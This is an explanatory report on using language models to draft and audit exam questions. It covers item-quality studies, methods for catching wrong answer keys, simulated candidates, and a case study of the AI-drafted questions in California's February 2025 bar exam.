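In *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Damor, Gill and colleagues (2026) gave 100 dental interns in India 30 unedited questions written by Claude Sonnet 5 and 30 written by experienced teachers. Two outside experts found no factual errors in either set, and ten other reviewers could not reliably tell the two sets apart. But 13 of the model's questions were very easy, with more than 85% of the interns answering correctly, compared with 3 of the teachers'. On five of the model's questions, each wrong option attracted fewer than 5% of the interns, so these questions tested very little.

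The table compares this study with four others. The fifth study is *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues, 2026), from a German medical school. The model's figure comes first in each pair.

| Study | Test-takers | Items | Human work on the drafts | Facility | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 142 | 50 / 50 | Selected and edited | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.28 |
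| Linde and colleagues | 128 | 24 / 24 | Screened and corrected | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.27 |
| Laupichler and colleagues | 145 | 20 / 20 | Checked for accuracy; no changes needed | 0.77 / 0.48 | 0.29 / 0.30 |
| Knight and colleagues | 159 | 25 / 25 | Selected for accuracy and coverage; light corrections | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Damor and colleagues | 100 | 30 / 30 | None | 0.84 / 0.715 (medians) | Model lower by 0.16 |

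Discrimination figures are comparable only within a row. Linde and Laupichler use a correlation, while the other three take the share of the strongest 27% of students who answered correctly and subtract the share of the weakest 27% who did.

The model's items were easier in every row, though in three of the five the gap could be due to chance. They discriminated clearly worse in the two studies where people did little to improve the drafts. In Knight and colleagues' exam, three of the 25 model-written items had negative discrimination, so weaker students did better on them than stronger ones. But Laupichler and colleagues' unedited model items discriminated as well as the human-written ones. Editing probably helps, but the studies also differ in model, subject and the quality of the human-written questions.

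Studies that found no difference are weaker evidence than they look. Given the spread that Linde and colleagues report, the true gap in discrimination could be anywhere from about 0.05 in favour of the human items to 0.09 in favour of the model's. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* tested only 24 doctors, who found the model's items easier (0.78 against 0.69). *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* found almost no difference between 15 model-written and 14 human-written items, but it had dropped a fifteenth human item with negative discrimination, which makes the human set look slightly better than it was.

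Isley and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,686 students in 91 classes. In 71 of the classes, students answered items that o3-mini had written for their course. In the other 20, all in statistics, they answered published practice questions for an Advanced Placement (AP) exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The researchers used a standard model of test answers, in which a student of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

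P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. Average discrimination was 1.3 for the AI items and 1.2 for the AP items, a difference that could be chance. The AI items were clearly easier: students got 60% of them right, against 39% of the AP items. The prompt had asked for questions on which an average student would score about 50%, and the researchers had kept the ten that the judge rated hardest.

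Different students took the two kinds of test. A shared pretest can adjust for differences in ability between the groups, but only if the groups improved equally over the term.

Easy items are least useful for ranking the strongest students. The information an item gives about a student is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the student's probability of answering correctly, so it is small when P is close to 1. With the study's average values, an AP item gives more than twice as much information as an AI item about a student two standard deviations above the mean. An exam used for admission to the most selective universities needs items that strong candidates sometimes get wrong. Isley and colleagues suggest having AI write the easier questions, which would suit a national exam fairly well.

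Most of these students were taking low-stakes practice tests. The drafts closest to a national exam come from *Large Language Models for the National Radiological Technologist Licensure Examination in Japan*, in which OpenAI's o3 wrote 192 items to the exam's official plan. The study had experts rate the items but did not test them on candidates.

### Keeping the questions secret

When a setter drafts questions with an online chatbot, the company that runs it may keep both the specification and the draft in its logs, where an employee or a hacker could find them. The company could keep these logs even if it promised not to train on the data. Gaokao setters would therefore need a private model inside their compound.

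An exam authority without its own model could still use an outside one if it separated drafting from selection. The model would write several thousand items across the whole syllabus, and the setters would choose and edit a few dozen on computers with no outside connection. The company running the model would then have the full pool but not know which items had been chosen. This protects broad subjects better than narrow ones, where even a large pool contains only a few distinct questions.

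A model can also closely reproduce a published question, which favours candidates who have practised it. Setters can run the duplicate filter against past papers, textbooks and mock exams, but no collection will include every school's practice sheets.

Candidates can use the same models as the setters. In *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, Wang and Prendergast (2025) tested how much this matters for medical certification by comparing questions that models wrote with a board's private guidance to questions they wrote from public information alone. The private guidance generally made the questions distinctive, but in several narrow areas, such as viral pneumonia and high blood pressure, the two sets passed the researchers' threshold for high similarity (0.65). A candidate who generates a few hundred questions on a narrow topic might therefore see one very like a real exam question,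 though they would still have to learn the medicine. Wang and Prendergast recommend that people lead the writing and that boards keep practice and exam items strictly apart and check similarity routinely.

Choosing a less common model may not help much. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that the distractors from all the models it tested resembled one another and generally did not resemble those written by people.

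### Why "AI predicted" papers fail

*高考“AI押题”，能让人弯道超车吗* (李, 2026) describes sellers in China who advertised AI predictions of questions before the 2026 gaokao, promising a hit rate of over 60%, and in some cases 80%. According to AI practitioners, the sellers collect about ten years of past papers, along with mock exams and study guides, and have a model generate new questions from them. 李 calls this rewriting old questions rather than predicting new ones. The hit rates also mean little unless the seller defines a hit. If naming a topic that comes up counts as a hit, a list of the main topics in the maths syllabus would score well every year.

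The education ministry included these products in its warning of 2 June 2026, which 郑 (2026) reports in *教育部发布2026年高考预警信息*. The ministry described sellers who pose as members of the question-setting team, and fraudsters who take a deposit and then block the buyer. It argued that the exam's direction and content keep changing, and that setters increasingly test ability and quality of thinking in ways meant to defeat prediction and rehearsed answers. It said that hoping for a high score from AI or "expert" predictions is unrealistic, and that time spent on such papers disrupts revision. The ministry also joined internet regulators and the police in a campaign against false exam advertising, according to 法治网 (2026), *“AI押题”等虚假宣传滋生*.

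Ma Wencheng, who teaches final-year Chinese in Beijing, gave a more specific reason in 北京青年报 (2026), *高考在即 警惕押题短视频误导考生*. Ma said that the city's setters collect the districts' mock papers before the exam and avoid what those papers covered, along with the year's most talked-about subjects. The newspaper found that nine of Beijing's last ten gaokao essay questions had no direct link to current affairs. This is good evidence against videos that predict essays from the news, but it is weaker for subjects like physics, where the syllabus limits what setters can ask.

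These defences work because people deliberately avoid the questions everyone expects. A setter who accepted a model's most typical drafts would weaken the defences, since candidates could generate much the same questions with a similar model. Setters could check drafts against popular models as they do against mock papers, by having several of these models predict the exam on an isolated machine and dropping any draft too close to a prediction.

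## Catching wrong answer keys and faulty questions

A wrong answer key takes marks from candidates who know the answer and gives them to some who don't. The damage is greater in exams that penalise wrong answers. Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training gives three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong one, as García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues explain in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). If the key is wrong, a candidate who knew the answer therefore loses four points.

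An exam board can look for faults before the exam by having people, models or programs solve each question, and after the exam by studying candidates' answers. Each check misses some faults, so a board gains most from combining checks that fail for different reasons.

### What can be wrong with a question

Most of the examples in this table use the thrown ball from earlier sections.

| Fault | Example |
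|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key gives the ball's acceleration at its highest point as zero instead of 9.8 m/s² downwards |
| Two right answers | A ball thrown up at 20 m/s is 15 m high after 1 s and again after 3 s, and both times are among the options |
| No right answer | The same ball takes 2 s to reach its highest point, but the options are 0.5 s, 1 s, 3 s and 4 s |
| Missing information | The question asks how long the ball takes to reach its highest point but does not give its starting speed |
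| Outdated fact | The key to "How many planets orbit the Sun?" is nine, the standard answer until 2006 |

Plainly wrong keys may be a small share of the faults. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 445 questions on which leading models disagreed. A second AI reviewer then tried to defend each key that Claude had criticised, and 60 of the criticisms held up. Of those 60 questions, 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, 15 had a second answer as good as the key, 4 had a wrong key and 2 were out of date. Clinicians have yet to review these verdicts, and questions on which models disagree are not typical of an exam. Still, a board that asks its checkers only whether the key is right could miss most such faults. It should also ask whether they can defend any other option and whether they had to assume anything the question doesn't state.

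The marking program may also reject a correct typed answer in an unexpected format. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of a program that accepts "4" but not "$4.00".

### Solving the question without the key

The simplest check is blind solving, in which a specialist answers the question without seeing the key and someone else compares that answer with the key. People who see the key first tend to look for reasons why it is right. The solver should not be the person who wrote the question, who will probably repeat any misunderstanding.

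Specialists often disagree with keys that turn out to be sound. García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared teaching staff's answers with the official keys to Spain's 2026 exams. The answers matched the keys on 97% of questions in medicine and 88% in psychology. At those rates, a 200-question exam would produce 6 disagreements to settle in medicine and 24 in psychology.

The rate can be higher for very difficult material. Scale AI helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions for testing AI, and had experts review part of the exam's biology, chemistry and health content. They disagreed with about 18% of the answers, according to an update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. A school exam should have far fewer disputed answers, but an exam board still needs a rule for settling disagreements, such as asking a third specialist or requiring a published source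 for the answer.

### Asking several models

Language models can do blind solving too, and much faster. The board gives several models each question without the key and flags any where their answers differ from the key.

The clearest evidence that models can catch wrong answer keys comes from the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark (MMLU), a large set of multiple-choice questions that developers use to compare models. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder put 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved (EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026). The models' answer was right on 61 of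 the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the second.

One disputed question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects America's net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

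When 12 strong models unanimously rejected a key, they were right at least 91% of the time. A looser rule produces many more false alarms. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it was not the key. Another model then checked about 1,000 of the flagged questions against authoritative sources and found that the key was wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%.

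Results from real exams also show why a person has to check each flag. For three statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam and none in the other two exams. One of the wrong keys listed sampling methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were hard, or relied on an image or another question that the models had not seen.

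An exam authority can tolerate many false alarms, because an exam has far fewer questions to check than a benchmark. In the Spanish study, about 19% of the questions were missed by at least one of 12 model set-ups. A board that flagged every such question in a 200-question paper would have about 39 to review, which a few specialists could do in a couple of days.

Flagging a question only when every model disagrees with its key would miss too many wrong keys. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes how experts rechecked part of MMLU by hand and produced a corrected set called MMLU-Redux. Yue and Vance's later study included 85 questions whose keys those experts had corrected. All 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them, so this rule would have missed the other 51, or 60%. The models probably gave different answers on some of the 51, and a looser rule would have caught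 those. On others, they may all have chosen the wrong key, which no rule based on disagreement can catch.

### Errors the models share with the key

When all the models give the same wrong answer as the key, the question looks the same as a sound one. Yue and Vance's result of 63 out of 69 is therefore good evidence that a key is suspect when strong models unanimously reject it, but it is very little help in estimating how many wrong keys the models accept.

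Models might share an error with the key for several reasons. They learned from many of the same textbooks and websites as the people who write questions, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. If the question is already public, its wrong key may have been in their training text. And if a model drafted the question, a similar model may repeat the same reasoning when it checks the key.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong on an image question, they chose the same wrong option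 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from wrong keys, since models that all choose the right answer to a question with a wrong key appear to share an error. But the pattern is too strong for a board to treat several models as independent opinions. The pattern may also get stronger as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

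Several checkers together miss far fewer wrong keys if their mistakes are independent. Suppose a 100-question paper has 3 wrong keys, and each of three checkers catches 90% of wrong keys. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a given wrong key with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. An average of 3 × 0.001 = 0.003 wrong keys per paper then go undetected, or about one in every 330 papers. If all three miss exactly the same keys, the average is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, a hundred times as many.

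Even 0.3 missed wrong keys per paper may be too optimistic. A board would probably estimate the 90% catch rate by planting errors in sound questions, and planted errors are likely to be easier to spot than an error that fooled a competent writer. If all three checkers miss the same 30% of real wrong keys, 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 per paper go undetected. No checker then catches more than 70% of real wrong keys, even if it caught 90% in the trial. A fourth checker that misses the same errors would hardly help.

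Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers. If they miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, then

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, both will miss the same 1% when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, ρ averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. At those values, the two checkers would both miss 4.2% and 3.3% of errors, respectively. By this estimate, choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In the tests, mixing families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8%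 to 8.9% with that method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A board would usually gain more from more accurate checkers.

Checkers can also share an error because they share instructions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched company filings for limits on debt. Other models then read a sample of 220 filings in which all four had found nothing, and found a limit in 16. The systems missed all 16 because of rules they shared, such as which passages to read or which kinds of clause to count, and not because they saw a clause and overlooked it. Exam checkers who all work from the same textbook extract would share its gaps.

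Telling a model to be more critical may do little. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical exam questions on which all eight answers from small models agreed. Between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the set of questions. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Evidence against the answer, retrieved from other documents, overturned 14–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. Giving checkers sources to consult is therefore worthwhile, though most of the shared errors remained.

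People also need to examine questions on which every model agrees with the key. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, then sent experts the 20 that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. *From Small to Large* also audited 60 questions that all its models had solved, and found no faults. But its auditor was another language model, which could have made the same mistakes as the models, and with a sample of only 60, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 5%. A national exam paper is short enough for people to check every question, while sampling makes more sense for a bank of thousands, like Duolingo's.

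### Computing the answer

A program can calculate the answers to many maths and physics questions without relying on anyone's judgement. Levelbrook's *Never Trust the Model's Answer Key* (2026), an engineer's account of building such a check, gives the example of a draft question about an object that starts at 18 m/s and accelerates at 3 m/s² for 11 seconds. The program works out the final speed (51 m/s) and the distance (379.5 m) from the numbers in the question, and rejects the draft if the model's key differs. It stores its own answers even when the key matches, and uses the same code to mark students' work.

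A program can also test the options meant to be wrong, so it would have found the second right answer in the draft question about the ball 15 m above its starting point.

Turning the words into equations is the weak point, because a programmer who misreads the question will calculate the answer to a different one. Formal checking has the same problem. A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof that exactly one option is correct, but only for the formal version of the question. *Fyan* (2026) tested an automated audit of whether formal statements matched their source text. In a set of 300 statements, the audit missed 46 that did not match. A person still has to compare the question with its formal version. Many questions, such as those about the causes of a war, have no formal version.

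### What a wrong key looks like in the results

An exam board can detect a wrong key in a pretest by comparing the answers that students of different ability choose. In the earlier example, 620 of 1,000 students chose B, the right answer. Suppose the board had recorded A as the key by mistake. The table below uses invented numbers and groups the students by their score on the rest of the test.

| Students | A (recorded key) | B (right answer) | C | D |
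|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 12% | 80% | 4% | 4% |
| Middle half | 25% | 62% | 6% | 7% |
| Bottom quarter | 38% | 44% | 8% | 10% |
| All | 25% | 62% | 6% | 7% |

With the wrong key, the facility is 0.25, no better than guessing, instead of 0.62. Discrimination is negative because 38% of the weakest students chose the recorded key but only 12% of the strongest did. The clearest sign is that 80% of the strongest students chose the same "wrong" option. A sound, difficult question can have an equally low facility, but strong students choose its key more often than weak ones do.

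Other faults produce different patterns in students' answers. If a question has two right answers, strong students tend to split between them. If it lacks information or has no right answer, their answers scatter across the options or they leave it blank, and the question's discrimination falls towards zero. An outdated key may look wrong only in schools with new textbooks, so a board should compare schools as well as students.

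A question can be sound even when its most popular answer is wrong. In the Spanish exams, the most popular answer differed from the key on 147 of 828 questions. On these questions, an average of 24.4% of candidates chose the key, compared with 79.5% of the model set-ups. A few of these keys may be wrong, but the models' agreement with them suggests that most of the questions are sound and catch a common misconception. A key is much more likely to be wrong if blind solvers also choose a different answer.

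The data can also fail to reveal a wrong key. If students and the question's writer learned the same error from the same textbook, the best-prepared students may choose the wrong key most often, and facility and discrimination will look normal. Only a correct calculation or a specialist who works out the answer from first principles is likely to reveal the error.

The number of students in the pretest also matters. When a question's true discrimination is near zero, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√n for n students, or 0.1 with 100 students and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 students, a board can spot a strongly negative value but cannot reliably tell a useless question from a mediocre one.

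### Between the exam and the results

After the exam, the board has every candidate's answers, so chance hardly affects the statistics. Scanners read multiple-choice answers quickly, so in China the board could analyse them while people are still marking essays.

The board should set its rules for flagging questions before the exam, so that nobody can adjust them to protect a favourite question. It might flag any question with discrimination below 0.1, and any where the strongest quarter of candidates prefer an option other than the key. Specialists should then solve the flagged questions without seeing the key or the statistics. The next section gives the question-level results from California's February 2025 bar exam, which used AI-assisted questions.

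If the key is wrong, the board can correct it before anyone receives a mark. If two answers are right, it can accept both. It must drop a question with no right answer, which is a smaller unfairness to candidates who spent a long time on it. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* describes how Spain's medical exam includes 10 reserve questions to replace any that have typographical errors, ambiguous wording, several right answers or none. These repairs are far easier before the board releases results than after universities have started offering places.

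### Can simulated candidates replace pretesting?

If a language model could answer as students do, an exam board could estimate the difficulty of secret questions without showing them to anyone. The simplest approach is to give the questions to several models and assume that those that are hard for the models will also be hard for people.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested this assumption with Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave 839 questions to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, making 12 configurations. The best configuration got 94.8% right. For the 828 questions with complete data, they compared the share of configurations that answered correctly with the share of candidates who did. The correlation was 0.40 overall, ranging from 0.30 in medicine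 to 0.49 in psychology.

One reason the correlation was so low is that 81% of the questions were answered correctly by all 12 configurations, so the results can't be used to rank those questions by difficulty. But the researchers' simulation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. If the models were just stronger candidates who found the same things difficult, the correlation should have been about 0.63, and about 51 questions should have been hard for people (under half correct) but easy for every configuration, whereas the study found 147. The study ran each configuration only once and covered a single year.

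Asking a model to imitate weaker students works better than asking it directly how hard a question is. *Take Out Your Calculators* simulated classes of 300 students at four levels of ability answering American school maths questions. The combined results of the best models correlated with real students' results at 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the grade. Asking models directly what percentage of students would succeed gave correlations near zero. Models that were weaker at maths made better simulated students, probably because strong models are bad at making realistic mistakes. The study recommends using simulation to screen questions before a trial with real students, but does not treat it as a complete replacement for the trial.

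Describing each simulated student in more detail can make difficulty estimates much more accurate. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models which of five fraction skills each simulated student had mastered. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, the rank correlation between estimated and real difficulty rose from 0.24 to 0.86 when they assigned the skills at random, and to 0.90 when they matched the mix of skills in a real group. But the test had only 15 questions on one narrow topic, and an exam board would need student data to know the real mix. It would be much harder to list the skills behind a long gaokao maths problem that combines several topics.

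Language models find it easier to rank questions by difficulty than to predict how hard they are. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 ranked questions well, with a correlation of 0.87, but its difficulty estimates were typically off by 1.9 on a scale where the questions ranged from −2 to 2. In another study, ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil. An authority that has promised to keep its exam as hard as last year's, as China's has, needs to know how difficult the questions actually are, because a correct ranking within one paper does not show whether the whole paper has become harder.

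The evidence from licensing exams is less encouraging. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) used questions from the American licensing exams for doctors and physician assistants. Its best approach used open models, which a board could run on its own machines, and combined their judgements about which of two questions was harder with other information, including how models answered the questions. The predictions had correlations of 0.447 and 0.494 with actual difficulty, about the same as direct ratings from Claude Opus 5. For the doctors' exam, though, the typical error was only about a tenth smaller than from predicting average difficulty for every question (0.278 against 0.311).

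Simulated candidates are also poor at finding wrong keys. They rely on the same knowledge as a model that answers questions without seeing the key, so they miss any error that the model shares with the key. *Take Out Your Calculators* found that they are also bad at predicting which wrong options students will choose. Their best use for now is to help a board get more information from a small pretest. The board could use them to drop questions that look far too easy and choose which of the others to try on students. Xiong and colleagues point out that statistical models can combine simulated predictions of difficulty with a limited number of real answers to produce more precise estimates. This would suit a board that can find only a hundred students it trusts to keep the questions secret.

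## The California bar exam of February 2025

Practising law in California normally requires passing the state's two-day bar exam. In February 2025, 4,231 people sat it, and 3,886 of them took its 200-question multiple-choice section. About eight weeks later, candidates learned that a contractor had drafted 29 of those questions with ChatGPT.

Exam authorities seldom publish results for individual questions, but in this case the California Supreme Court, which controls admission to the profession, demanded an explanation, and the legislature ordered an audit. The State Bar's petition to the court and the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) let readers compare AI-drafted and human-written questions in a live licensing exam. They also describe how the AI-drafted questions came to be included, which was due more to a gap in a contract than to any plan to use AI.

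### Why the State Bar left its old supplier

The State Bar of California, the public body that licenses lawyers, had long bought its multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). The NCBE requires candidates to answer its questions in person, at sites that the licensing authority runs. Halls and invigilators had become expensive, and the fund that pays for the exam was on course to be insolvent by 2026, according to the State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits in Support of Request*. In May 2024, staff estimated that the two exams of 2025 would cost $8.4 million in person, but only $4.4 million if candidates could choose to sit them remotely. The February exam alone ended up costing $5.1 million.

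To offer a remote exam, the State Bar needed new questions. It chose Kaplan, a company best known for exam-preparation courses, to write them. Two days before the board was to consider the deal, the NCBE wrote to Kaplan about protecting its copyright, and the contract was delayed by about three months. Kaplan and the State Bar signed on 9 August 2024, six months before the exam, although Kaplan would have preferred to start with the July 2025 exam. The NCBE, by comparison, can take up to three years to develop its questions.

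The State Bar could still have bought the NCBE's questions until 1 November. It had planned to pretest some of its new questions in October, but the trial was postponed to 8 and 9 November, so it gave up its only fallback before it had any results.

### The gap in Kaplan's contract

The multiple-choice section covers seven subjects, each divided into topics with a set share of the questions. Kaplan's contract called for roughly equal numbers of questions in each subject but did not list the topics. It also let Kaplan draw on the State Bar's exam for first-year law students, which covers only contracts, criminal law and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). The first-year questions that staff selected omitted several criminal-procedure topics, such as police searches and confessions, and did not fully cover negligence. Staff noticed these gaps in October 2024, when they began to work out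 the proportions.

Staff assumed that Kaplan had no time to fill the gap, so on 30 October they asked ACS Ventures to write questions for the real exam. ACS, a firm of psychometricians (specialists in the statistics of testing), already analysed the exam's results. In August it had recommended pretesting 49 questions, 14 more than Kaplan's contract provided for, and it had written the extra 14 after staff asked it to in September.

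ACS wrote prompts for the topics, ran them through ChatGPT and edited the results into a standard structure. According to the State Bar of California's April 2025 petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, ACS did not check the results for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers before sending them on.

Kaplan's contract would not have allowed this. It required people to conceive and write the questions, allowed only a trivial amount of AI-generated text, and banned AI tools that were open to third parties. The clause mainly protected the State Bar's copyright, but it would also have kept live exam questions out of a public chatbot. ACS's contract had no such clause and did not cover question writing. Staff relied instead on a general provision for extra research and advice.

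The California State Auditor objected that staff used AI, a major change, without telling the executive director, the board of trustees or the Committee of Bar Examiners, which is responsible for the exam's questions. Nobody now at the State Bar can identify who made the decision. The auditor did not object to AI as such, and noted that the Supreme Court had recommended in October 2024 that the State Bar look into it.

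### What review the questions had

Panels of law teachers and lawyers reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. They considered whether the answer key was right, whether the other options were plausible but wrong, and whether each question suited an entry-level lawyer. One expert then edited questions in all seven subjects for legal accuracy. The NCBE uses two experts per subject, or 14 in all.

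The expert did not edit 23 questions from the November trial, which staff left unchanged so that the trial results would still apply. Twelve days before the exam, the expert read all 200 questions and reported that 60 needed small corrections to wording or grammar and another six might be legally inaccurate. By then the State Bar had printed the papers and loaded the questions onto the exam platform, so candidates got the uncorrected questions.

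The State Bar of California later told the court that at least one expert had reviewed every question for legal accuracy before the exam. For those 23 questions, the only such review was the final reading, which came too late to change anything.

The November trial tested 14 questions that ACS had drafted with ChatGPT and 35 from Kaplan. The State Bar kept the 35 that performed best, 11 from ACS and 24 from Kaplan. In this small trial, the AI-drafted questions did at least as well as Kaplan's. The other 165 questions in the exam had no trial.

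### How the AI-drafted questions performed

After the exam, ACS analysed all 200 items and flagged those that were too easy or too hard, that discriminated poorly between stronger and weaker candidates, or whose wrong options attracted too few candidates. The table shows the results by the source of the items, using data from the California State Auditor.

| | Drafted by ACS with AI | Kaplan | First-year exam |
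|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Items with performance issues | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Items removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Items scored | 23 | 100 | 48 |

That left 171 scored items. By coincidence, 171 is also the number of items that did not come from ACS, and these are the natural comparison group. The usual test divides the gap between two shares by the gap that chance would typically produce:

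z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items with a problem in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items in each group, and p is the overall share. A z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Performance issues affected 13 of 29 items in the first group and 27 of 171 in the second, which gives a z of about 3.6. Removals affected 6 of 29 and 23 of 171, which gives a z of about 1.0, a difference that chance could easily produce.

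But removals are a poor measure of quality. The State Bar removed 17 items for negative discrimination, eight more to reach its target of 175, and another four because the expert doubted the law in them. None of those last 12 came from ACS, and some were sound. One had a discrimination of 0.30, among the better values in the exam. Negative discrimination led to the removal of 6 of the 29 AI-drafted items and 11 of the 171 others. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

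The petition also excludes the removed items from its averages for item discrimination, which makes the sources look more alike. It reports 0.18 for the AI-drafted items, 0.21 for Kaplan's and 0.19 for the first-year items. With the removed items included, the averages are about 0.13 for the AI-drafted items and 0.18 for each of the other two groups.

It is less clear what was wrong with the AI-drafted items. None of the six items that the expert thought might be legally inaccurate came from ACS, but with so few items that could be chance. On three of ACS's six removed items, more candidates chose a single wrong option than chose the answer marked correct. Together with the items' negative discrimination, this suggests that the marked answer was wrong or disputable. The petition gives only the statistics, so outsiders cannot check the questions.

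### Other explanations for the gap

The AI-drafted items differed from the others in more than the use of AI. ACS wrote them late, without lawyers, and on topics that the other sources had not covered. The audit's appendix breaks the flags down by subject, which makes it possible to test the effect of subject.

| Subject | AI-drafted items with issues | Other items with issues |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law and procedure | 8 of 14 | 1 of 15 |
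| Torts | 4 of 7 | 7 of 21 |
| The other five subjects | 1 of 8 | 19 of 135 |

Differences in subject explain part of the gap. If source made no difference within each subject, about 8 of the AI-drafted items would be expected to have issues, but 13 did. Adjusting for subject lowers the z statistic from 3.6 to about 2.5. Differences in topic within a subject may also contribute. In criminal law, ACS was filling in the procedure topics that the first-year questions lacked, and good questions on those topics may be harder to write.

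The eight AI-drafted items in the last row, only one of which had a problem, probably all came from the November trial, for which staff had ordered two questions per subject. If so, at least 9 of the 18 AI-drafted items that went into the exam without a trial had performance issues, and the overall figure of 45% understates the rate for untested items.

Kaplan was also rushed, but only 16% of its items had issues. ACS started later, so haste may still account for some of the difference. Items from every source received little review, though this does more damage when the drafts are worse to begin with.

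The lack of legal training is probably the most important of these factors. Kaplan's lawyers write, edit and review each question over several rounds, and they got their questions back to correct after the panels had seen them. No lawyer saw ACS's questions until they reached the State Bar's reviewers. In the studies of medical and dental students described earlier, the AI-drafted items that were clearly worse at separating strong students from weak ones were also those that people had done little to improve.

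More review of the same kind might not have been enough. The panels had raised concerns about 17 of the 29 removed items, and the expert had passed all 25 that he edited. The California State Auditor treats this as a failure of review, which is partly unfair because some of those items were sound and others had faults that may only show up when candidates try to answer them. A larger trial would have been a better safeguard.

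These results are good evidence that this process produced worse questions than Kaplan's did, but weak evidence about what lawyers could produce with a language model, especially a current one, since ACS used ChatGPT as it was in autumn 2024. The 29 items came from one firm using one chatbot, so they probably share faults, and the z values overstate the amount of independent evidence. The auditor could not establish how reliable the State Bar's item records were, but judged the evidence sufficient for its findings.

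### The platform failures

The exam is better known for its software failures than for its AI-drafted questions. Another contractor, Meazure Learning, delivered it online, and more than half of the candidates who answered a survey reported crashes or freezes. The State Bar responded to these failures by adjusting the scores, which raised the pass rate from an estimated 36% to 65%. The rise therefore does not measure the harm done by the AI-drafted questions.

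The failures slightly affect the item statistics. One of Kaplan's nine items with negative discrimination, a question on constitutional law, seems to have malfunctioned so that only a few candidates could answer it. Crashes would also have added noise to the statistics for other items, but there is no obvious reason they would have affected ACS's questions more than Kaplan's.

### Disclosure, defence and criticism

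The State Bar disclosed the use of AI in a news release on 21 April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court's justices had not known about it beforehand. They told the State Bar to explain how and why it had used AI.

In public meetings after the exam, some candidates had already complained of typos and strange wording that made them suspect AI, according to the Daily Journal's *AI-generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says* (2025). They were right that AI had drafted some questions, but typos were poor evidence for it. The expert had found 60 questions that needed small corrections, and AI had drafted only 29 questions in total, so people had written at least 31 of the 60.

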